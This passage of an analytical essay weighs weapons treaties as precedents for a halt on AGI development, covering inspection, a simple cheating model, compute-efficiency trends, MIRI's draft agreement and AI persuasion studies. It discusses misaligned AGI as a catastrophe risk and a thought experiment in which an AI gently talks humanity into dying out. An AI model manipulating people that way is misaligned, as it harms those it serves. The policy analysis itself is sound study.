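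Some of the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found nothing. By then the Soviet programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than sixteen years. Earlier visits would have removed one excuse for the programme, though they might not have changed the minds of Soviet leaders, who had other reasons to want the weapons.

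Governments did try to add inspections later. They negotiated for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a paper on laws for synthetic DNA, argues that the existing treaty could already support a duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences if its members clarified that it did, but expects consensus on new or expanded obligations to be difficult. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sign an AI halt first and add inspections afterwards.

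### Nuclear weapons

The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best historical evidence that countries can leave a terrible capability unused for decades. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and scientists to build them. These figures come from *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

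The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they open their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Experts concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. Inspectors had been checking whether declared sites were being used as declared, which could not reveal secret sites. The IAEA then committed to looking for undeclared material as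 well, and in 1997 it approved an additional agreement that gives its inspectors stronger powers. Even so, it largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. AI inspectors would likewise have to check what known data centres were computing and search for hidden ones.

Sceptics think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has merely attracted countries that didn't want the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that this is hard to refute because countries choose whether to join. One may join because it never wanted a bomb, and another because its allies pressed it to. In a third, new leaders may regret their predecessors' promise but hesitate to expel the inspectors because everyone would guess why. All three look the same in the data. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found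 mixed results or no significant relationship.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in 2016 by comparing members of the treaty with non-members that had appeared about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14% chance. Over twenty years, those rates would give about a 75% chance for a non-member and 20% for a member. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that governments hide their wish for a bomb, so the comparison may have missed the most important difference between members and non-members.

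If the estimate is right, the treaty has worked well for nuclear weapons, but the same rate would be alarming for AGI. Suppose ten countries could build AGI, and each had a 1.14% chance of secretly trying in any year of a thirty-year halt. The chance that none of them tried would be 0.9886³⁰⁰, or about 3%. Not every attempt would succeed, and inspectors might catch most of them in time. But the world might not survive even one misaligned AGI, whereas it has survived five additional nuclear states since 1963.

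### What kept countries from building the bomb

Most governments already believed that nuclear war would be terrible, but it was harder to convince each of them that it was better off without its own bomb. The two superpowers had a common interest in doing so. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised them both, and CSIS credits it with bringing them together to create the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pressed their allies to join, and members also got help with civilian nuclear technology. Nuclear plant operators then had a reason to want their governments to comply, since a breach could disrupt their business. A halt that left today's AI legal might give the companies that sell it a similar reason to want compliance.

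Washington and Moscow had opposing objectives throughout the Cold War, yet both preferred a world in which fewer countries had the bomb. Rivals can agree on one danger while disagreeing about nearly everything else, if both see the danger. This is a partial reply to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, which argues more broadly that rivals' opposing objectives make meaningful arms control agreements impossible.

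Incentives can also persuade a country to give up a programme it has already started. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that lasting peacetime commitments encourage this most effectively, and that coercion works less well. A government that feels threatened has more reason to want a weapon. For an AI halt, this suggests offering security guarantees or a share of the benefits of existing AI, along with threats.

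Inspectors gave other governments the information they needed to act. The NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so individual governments have to impose sanctions or threaten force, and they can do that only if they know about a breach. CSIS credits the IAEA's reports with exposing much of Iran's secret programme from 2003 onward. Inspectors also confirmed that Libya had dismantled its programme after renouncing it in 2003, which let other governments reward the decision.

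### Iran in 2026

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors. It has since let them visit undamaged sites occasionally, but not the bombed ones, where it says the strikes made safe access impossible. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2026. On September 9 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the move and both have a veto there.

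On November 12, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The assembly argued that repeated threats showed Iran could no longer place its hopes in the responsible international bodies, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency. A member needs to give only three months' notice to leave. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) describes the treaty as under strain after its 191 parties again failed to agree on a joint document this year. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes that failure mainly to the dispute over Iran.

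The bombing was meant to remove the means of building a weapon, but it also left inspectors unable to see what survived. Force against a country suspected of breaking an AI halt could have the same effect. Chips may be easier to move than a damaged enrichment plant, and a government under attack would have more reason to hide them. Exposing a breach also doesn't guarantee a penalty. It is public knowledge that inspectors are locked out in Iran, yet the council remains divided about what to do.

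### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since it took effect in April 1997. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watch members destroy their stocks, and visit commercial chemical plants. Members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Any country with an advanced chemical industry could make more chemical weapons, but almost none has.

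There have still been serious violations. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to strike. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. But it kept some capability, and international investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than eighty people. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights four years after that attack. Russia declared in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain held the Russian state responsible.

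Inspection made a large difference here because rival armies could watch each other destroy their stocks, so neither had to disarm on trust. But it couldn't reveal everything a determined government hid or force other governments to punish a violator.

Shulman said that verification had worked for chemical weapons, but he thought it was only part of the reason the agreement held. He considered it central to the deal that these weapons have little military use against a prepared army. Some countries have used them anyway, and an AI halt would require countries to give up something they want much more. The chemical treaty also survived violations such as Syria's because each attack, however horrible, was limited, and other countries could condemn it and carry on.

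### What the average treaty achieves

Three treaties are a small sample. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much wider review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, converted the results to a common statistical scale, and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

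Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the result for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled studies showed no measurable benefit from other treaties, and some seem to have done harm. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that nobody will punish them for a breach.

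Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature the researchers linked to better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because drafters weaken the text each time they accommodate another government. This last finding is mildly encouraging for a halt that begins with a few great powers.

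The finding about oversight is compatible with Shulman's claim that verification worked, though the two seem to conflict. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports on themselves. An inspector who can enter a chemical plant learns much more. Even good inspection changes little if countries face no consequences for the violations inspectors find.

The finding about enforcement is much weaker than it sounds. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had any. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement rests on two environmental treaties. A halt would be a security treaty with penalties, and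 the review contains no direct evidence about treaties of that kind.

The success of trade treaties may also be partly an illusion. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested whether membership in the world trade system appeared to affect outcomes that it should influence little or not at all. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of them, where chance alone would normally produce about 5%. A minor treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates. Countries that join treaties differ from those that don't in ways that researchers can't fully measure, and the effects of those differences are then attributed to the treaty. This casts doubt on one of the largest benefits in the 2022 review, a fall in child labour among members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

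Selection doesn't prove that treaties are useless. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out that a treaty can attract countries that already intend to comply and also hold them to it when they are later tempted to break it. The review justifies low expectations of a treaty that consists only of promises. It can't show how well an inspected and enforced halt would work, because nobody has tried one.

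### A simple model of cheating

A small model, with invented numbers, can show how belief, inspection and punishment work together. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build AGI secretly during a halt. Let *G* be what it gains if the project goes well, *p* the chance it sees of a catastrophe, *D* the cost of that catastrophe, *d* the chance that others detect the project, and *L* the penalty if they do. It cheats if

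*G*(1 − *p*) > *pD* + *dL*

The left side is the expected gain, which the government gets only if there is no catastrophe. The right side is the total expected harm from catastrophe and punishment. Let *G* be 100, *D* 1,000 and *L* 150.

| Believed chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 98 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Cheat |
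| 10% | 10% | 90 | 100 + 15 = 115 | Comply |
| 2% | 60% | 98 | 20 + 90 = 110 | Comply |
| 5% | 35% | 95 | 50 + 52.5 = 102.5 | Comply |

A government that thinks the danger is small and inspection is poor will cheat. Either a much more frightening argument or much better inspection can change its decision. In the last row, a moderate improvement in both is enough, though neither would be alone. For example, with *p* at 5% and detection still at 10%, the expected cost would be only 65, so the government would cheat.

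Changing minds can therefore keep an agreement in force as well as bring it about. With these numbers, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe above about 9% would comply even without inspectors, much as Nixon gave up biological weapons without them. A government that sees no danger would comply only if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. An AI that found a cheap, reliable way to detect large training runs could contribute as much as one that produced convincing evidence of danger.

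In the model, a demonstration can also backfire. Suppose it raises *p* from 2% to 10% but also convinces the government that AGI is twice as valuable, so that *G* becomes 200. The expected gain is then 180 and the expected cost is still 115, so the government cheats. Mayer saw the same problem with a failed AI takeover.

If nobody will impose the penalty, *L* falls to zero and detection no longer matters. The cases of Syria and Iran suggest that governments should expect *L* to be smaller than a treaty's text implies, especially for a country with a friendly government on the Security Council.

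### Why the rival has to believe it too

The model so far applies only if nobody else is building AGI. If a rival is certain to build it anyway, a government may reason that it will face the catastrophe whatever it does. The term *pD* is then the same whether or not the government cheats, so it cancels out, and the government cheats if *G*(1 − *p*) > *dL*. With *p* at 10% and *d* at 10%, the gain is 90 and the expected penalty is 15, so the belief that deterred the government from cheating in the table no longer does. Even with *p* at 50%, the gain would be 50 and the expected penalty 15.

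The government doesn't have to be certain about its rival. If *r* is the chance it gives to the rival's cheating, its own cheating adds to the danger only when the rival is honest, so it cheats if

*G*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *r*)*pD* + *dL*

With *p* and *d* both at 10%, a government starts to cheat once *r* rises above 25%. Two governments could both be convinced of the danger and prefer a halt, yet still build AGI because each thought there was a one-in-three chance that the other was building it.

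The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger to the first, and governments should question it. If the two projects could fail independently, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, building a second AGI would raise the total risk from 10% to 19%. Those nine percentage points would add an expected loss of 90, or 105 once the penalty is included. The chance that both projects went well would be 81%, so the expected gain would be only 81. Complying would then be better even if the rival were certain to cheat. Leaders in a race tend to see it differently, because they hope to finish first and expect their own project to be safer.

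Private persuasion is therefore not enough. Each government has to see that the others accept the danger and will keep accepting it. An AI that convinced one president in confidential conversations would do little to reassure a rival, while evidence that scientists from both countries had examined together might change both *p* and *r*. Inspections deter governments that are tempted to cheat and reassure those that are not. Alibek's tour of the American sites provided that reassurance, but far too late.

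### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison is the most hopeful one. Yudkowsky said that things had gone surprisingly well with nuclear weapons, compared with the history of great powers before 1946, but he attributed this to features that AI lacks. Nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. Not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed countries, and the few powers that had the technology didn't want it to spread.

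His main objection, which he also made with the gold-producing machine, is that owners gain more from AI the further they develop it, and nobody knows at what point it becomes fatal. In the model, *G* keeps growing while governments argue about *p*. A nuclear power with a thousand warheads gains little from another thousand, but a country whose AI runs half its economy would expect to gain a great deal from a better one. A general who orders a nuclear strike also knows what the weapon will do, whereas a company could start the fatal training run believing it was much like the last.

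Older treaties support the point about usefulness. Krepon (2012) argues that the failure of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s is not a good argument against nuclear arms control, partly because nuclear weapons, unlike surface warships, are not useful instruments of war. Japan, which did find warships useful, announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave the naval limits, and they lapsed two years later. AI looks more like warships than nuclear weapons in this respect.

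Ngo first answered that nuclear power, like the gold machine, is valuable. Countries have managed to share reactors while restricting bombs, so a valuable technology can sometimes be controlled. Yudkowsky replied, after Ngo had left the conversation, that he thought nuclear plants were more like narrow AI, which does only particular tasks. Building more plants creates more wealth, and some designs help a country towards a bomb, but no plant has the gold machine's unmarked fatal setting. This seems right. The IAEA knows how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but AI inspectors would have no such figure, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a fatal AGI. A treaty would therefore have to set its limit well below the likely danger, and its members would have to give up valuable systems that were probably safe.

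Ngo's second answer was about the limits of foresight. He imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first nuclear bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards, and that no government would be competent enough to stop them. Ngo doubted that he could have found a convincing reply at the time. He thought the earlier Yudkowsky would have called an accurate account of the next eighty years "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky replied with a drawn-out "maybe". The example gives good reason not to treat the absence of a plan in 2021 as proof that none exists. But the prediction failed partly by luck, because enriching uranium happened to be very hard.

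Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. Ngo guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much competent effort as the world put into banning chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought it would take something closer to the effort of the First World War, including credible threats of force against former allies. He argued that people had hated chemical weapons and nobody was making a fortune from the factories that could produce them, and he compared an AI ban to banning the advanced metalworking that countries use to build aircraft. Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, but he objected that metalworking exists all over the world, while the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain that depended on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing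 them. This persuaded Yudkowsky to lower his estimate somewhat, though he worried that other countries would copy the supply chain.

Ngo, by contrast, concluded that his proposals needed too much competent effort to justify his initial optimism. He still expected arguments about the danger to grow much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of misaligned AI, and he thought that finding and publicising such examples would be especially effective. That would raise *p* for many governments at once. But it would not make chips as easy to control as uranium, because a bomb needs about as much uranium as it ever did, while the computing power needed for a given AI keeps falling.

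## How long a halt could hold as AGI becomes cheaper to build

Suppose that training an AGI today would take 100,000 advanced AI chips, and that inspectors could find any secret cluster of more than 100. A government that wanted to cheat could hide only a thousandth of the chips it needed. But if better methods halve the number needed every eight months, 100 chips would be enough after about ten halvings, or a little under seven years.

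Let *R* be the computing power needed today divided by the largest amount that somebody can hide, and let *h* be the time in which the need halves. After a time *t*, the need has fallen by a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*). The halt stops being secure when that factor reaches *R*, which happens after

*T* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

With *R* at 1,000, log₂(*R*) is just under 10, so the halt holds for about ten halving times.

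| Halving time (*h*) | Where the figure comes from | How long the halt holds (*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | A common estimate for language models | 6.6 years |
| 15.4 months | A 44-fold gain in seven years | 12.8 years |
| 5 years | An assumption: strict limits slow research down | 50 years |

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a finding by OpenAI researchers that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers that controlled all the training chips could keep AGI locked up for that long. But he was assuming that nobody was tempted to make the AGI more powerful and that everybody knew the point at which it became dangerous.

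The value of *R* is a guess, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. We know slightly more about what inspectors could find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An error in *R* has a limited effect on *T*. If AGI needed only 10,000 chips, *R* would be 100, and a halt with an eight-month halving time would hold for 4.4 years instead of 6.6. An error in *h* matters more, because doubling or halving *h* doubles or halves *T*.

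### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that methods improve steadily, but some improvements come suddenly. Yudkowsky worried about another change as large as the arrival of deep learning, which he dated to 2006. After such a change, he thought, the great powers would have to control individual GPUs. Ngo doubted that one was coming, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously over decades. Yudkowsky replied that for a long time big neural networks hadn't worked, however much computing power people gave them. He didn't expect today's training methods to stay dominant if the world lasted another ten or twenty years, so a long halt would be more likely than a short one to face such a change.

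Even a smaller jump can shorten a halt substantially. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. With an eight-month halving time, a jump of that size would shorten a halt by almost two years. If limits on research had stretched the halving time to five years, the same jump would remove 14 of the 50 years.

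Better chips would also shorten a halt, because a cheat could fit more computing power into the same hidden room and use less electricity. AI might also speed up the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that help improve their successors while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. If governments stopped developers from training new models but let existing ones do AI research, *h* might shrink during the halt.

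A halt might also outlast *T*. A secret team with enough chips still needs skilled people, data and time for failed attempts, so the danger could return at *T* without disaster following right away. Efficiency must also reach a limit eventually, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if human ingenuity could get an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

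### How fast the need is falling

Several estimates put the halving time near eight months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, got that figure by comparing hundreds of models, and it implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei guessed a four-fold gain each year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a three-fold gain using the falling cost of running openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a 3.5-fold gain each year.

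Newer work makes the agreement look less solid. Tadepalli pooled four estimates in October 2026 and got a halving time of about nine months, with a range of four to twenty months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gain at several-fold a year and possibly ten-fold or more. Epoch also points out that part of the gain comes from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name.

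MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the fastest estimate. For each of several levels of ability, it measures how quickly the least computing power any model had needed to reach that level fell. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year. When a critic objected that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power some of these models used, the author replied that levels without such models still gave gains of 16- to 26-fold.

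| Estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | *T* if *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, slow end | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 16 years |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.7 years |

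The figures don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's 60-fold figure is about catching up with an ability somebody else has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train their models on the output of better ones, but a secret project trying to build the first AGI during a halt would have no leader to copy. The figure therefore probably overstates the danger to a halt that begins well before anyone has AGI, though it would be much more relevant to a halt that began just after someone had built one.

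### What this means for small secret projects

The rate may also depend on how much computing power a project has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power each model then needed to do equally well. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a ten-fold gain, and they estimated from published work that others contributed less than another ten-fold.

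Most of the missing gain seemed to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, and found that LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to models the size of those in 2023, the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data together accounted for most of a total gain of about 3,400-fold. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had about 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the leading models have many billions.

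On this account, better methods have helped small projects far less than large ones. A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years means a halving time of at least 20 months, so a halt with *R* at 1,000 could hold for more than 16 years. But "small" here means a training run of about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern AI chip can finish in under a minute. Sixteen such chips need about ten days to match the 2023 training runs in the extrapolation. The finding is therefore reassuring about hobbyists, but it is weak evidence about what a government could do with a hundred hidden chips.

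Another part of the finding is more helpful, because researchers without large computers will have trouble recognising the best ideas if those ideas show their value only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the biggest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. Limits on chips would then slow the search for better methods, and *h* would grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models a similar link, in which halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

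### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI turned to politics after judging its technical research largely a failure, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues there published a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins. They would at first be the only members of the coalition's executive council, each with a veto. The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, and chips by comparison with Nvidia's H100.

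| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
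| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in registered and monitored data centres |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at the time, so very few private individuals would own that many. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one.

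Members would have 120 days to register their large clusters and move them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, which let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. If nobody could verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

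The draft would also require members to prohibit or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or lets people train a model across many scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

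The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use force against it if it then worked towards superintelligence. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Ending them would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI.

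### How the limits lengthen a halt

Monitoring raises *R* because it reduces what a cheat can hide. Limits on research raise *h*. Suppose better inspection cuts the largest cluster that somebody can hide from 100 chips to 16. The halt then lasts about 2.6 halvings longer, which is 21 months if the number of chips needed for AGI halves every eight months, or 13 years if it halves every five years. Better monitoring therefore extends a halt by much more once research has slowed.

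Without limits on research, monitoring would soon have to become extreme. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which they think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a treaty proposal by Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve. That would keep the law up to date but wouldn't make smaller clusters easier to find.

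### Doubts about the draft

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their agreement, and that checking compliance with its limits on research would be hard. Spies would probably notice a large project, but a handful of people could use ordinary computers to look for a new kind of AI. Finding one could shorten a halt more suddenly than anything else.

Another weakness is that each surprise inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. This makes the formal inspections weakest between the two countries where the halt most needs to work. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services, but their suspicions may be hard to prove.

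The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that openly broke the agreement could start training at once. If the whole chip industry had been dismantled, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they expect good monitoring and a credible threat of force to be enough.

Scher and colleagues' judgement that today's AI is safe to keep using is already out of date. In August 2025 they wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. By October 2026, Tadepalli notes, AI companies were reporting that AI speeds up their own research. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the permitted models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would get harder the longer governments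 waited, and might become impossible.

### Enforcement tools made by AI

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that a moratorium would last long enough with today's enforcement suggested supporting it with AIs built for particular tasks. These AIs could make the moratorium more reliable by improving computer security and chip tracking. They could also advance medicine and biotechnology, so that people would give up less by waiting for superintelligence.

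Going roughly by the formula, an AI that searched electricity records and satellite images, and so cut the largest cluster somebody could hide from 100 chips to ten, would extend a halt by more than two years if the halving time were eight months, and by almost 17 years if it were five years. Finding hidden clusters suits a passively safe AI better than persuading ministers does, because the AI would need to understand power cables and cooling systems rather than people. Inspectors could also check its findings by visiting the building.

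Someone who disagreed with the commenter was thinking of much more powerful tools, which he expected to surprise most governments, destroy trust and cause conflicts that might raise the risk of extinction even if AGI arrived later. This is a serious objection to a tool that one country builds in secret to disable another's data centres, but it applies much less to a detector that American and Chinese engineers designed and tested together.

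### What the time is for

A halt improves the odds only if people use the time, and the main proposals for using it are alignment research and human enhancement. Scher and colleagues would also prepare for mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the concentration of power. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with today's race, but might not be enough.

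Human enhancement could take much longer. If the first children with greatly enhanced intelligence were born on the day a halt began, they would be in primary school after 6.6 years and starting secondary school after 12.8. They could contribute to alignment research for a good part of a 50-year halt, but probably not before its third decade. Enhancing adults would be quicker, if anyone found a safe way to do it. A plan that relies on enhanced children therefore needs strict and lasting limits on AI research.

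Alignment researchers could start at once, but they might need the kind of AI that the halt forbids. Some developers hope to automate alignment research, and if that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. The first AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Under their agreement, people would do most of the work, studying models no more powerful than today's. If the most important failures appear only in stronger systems, as Yudkowsky expects, even 50 years of such work might not uncover them.

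### Pressure from inside

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals an AI should have, argues that stopping every rival may still leave little time. In one of his thought experiments, a man called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down all competing projects and guarantees that the next AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. The designers no longer have to race anyone, but "internal time pressure" forces them to choose that goal quickly. In reality, such pressure might come from a leader who expects to lose power, or from voters who want cures for their diseases now.

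One of the proposed goals is to maximise the combined satisfaction of everybody's wishes, after adjusting them so that each person counts equally. It has a flaw that would be obvious once explained, but nobody has explained it. The resulting AI gives people centuries of pleasant life while gently talking them out of living longer or maintaining the population. Humanity dies out within a few dozen generations, and no one objects. Cederborg concludes that people should start studying which goals are safe before any halt begins, because they may not have enough time once it has begun.

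The example depends on many convenient assumptions, and a treaty would leave nobody with an AI like Dave's. But a treaty would also face pressure from its own members. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. As better methods make secret projects easier, leaders have more reason to abandon the agreement, so it could collapse well before *T*.

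### A halt with no way out

If *h* is finite, a halt with no plan for ending it safely only postpones the danger. Raemon's objection to calling mere delays pivotal would then apply, even to a delay of 50 years. A halt could last forever only if research stopped completely. Such a halt would end the acute risk period but, like the joker in Arbital's deck, it would rule out the good superintelligences along with the bad ones.

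A halt could also become permanent by accident. The economist Robin Hanson worries that humanity might never make enough progress to feel safe lifting one. The commenter who proposed the enforcement tools sees little reason to expect this, since researchers could test their theories on narrow AIs as these gradually improved. "We haven't been at it for even a million years yet," the commenter wrote. Such testing would require letting some AI improve during the halt, and people could use some of what they learned to build AGI more cheaply.

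## What experiments show about AI's power to persuade

A decades-long halt would need the support of officials who are still children when it begins, so somebody would have to keep making the case for it. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how well AI can persuade people. They had chatbots talk with members of the public, mostly about subjects far from AGI, such as conspiracy theories and elections.

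### Conspiracy theories and elections

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such beliefs. Participants first described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The AI then tried to talk them out of it, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the effect had not noticeably shrunk two months later. Believers in the same theory often have different reasons for it, and the AI could respond to each person's own reasons.

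In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the main findings held. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

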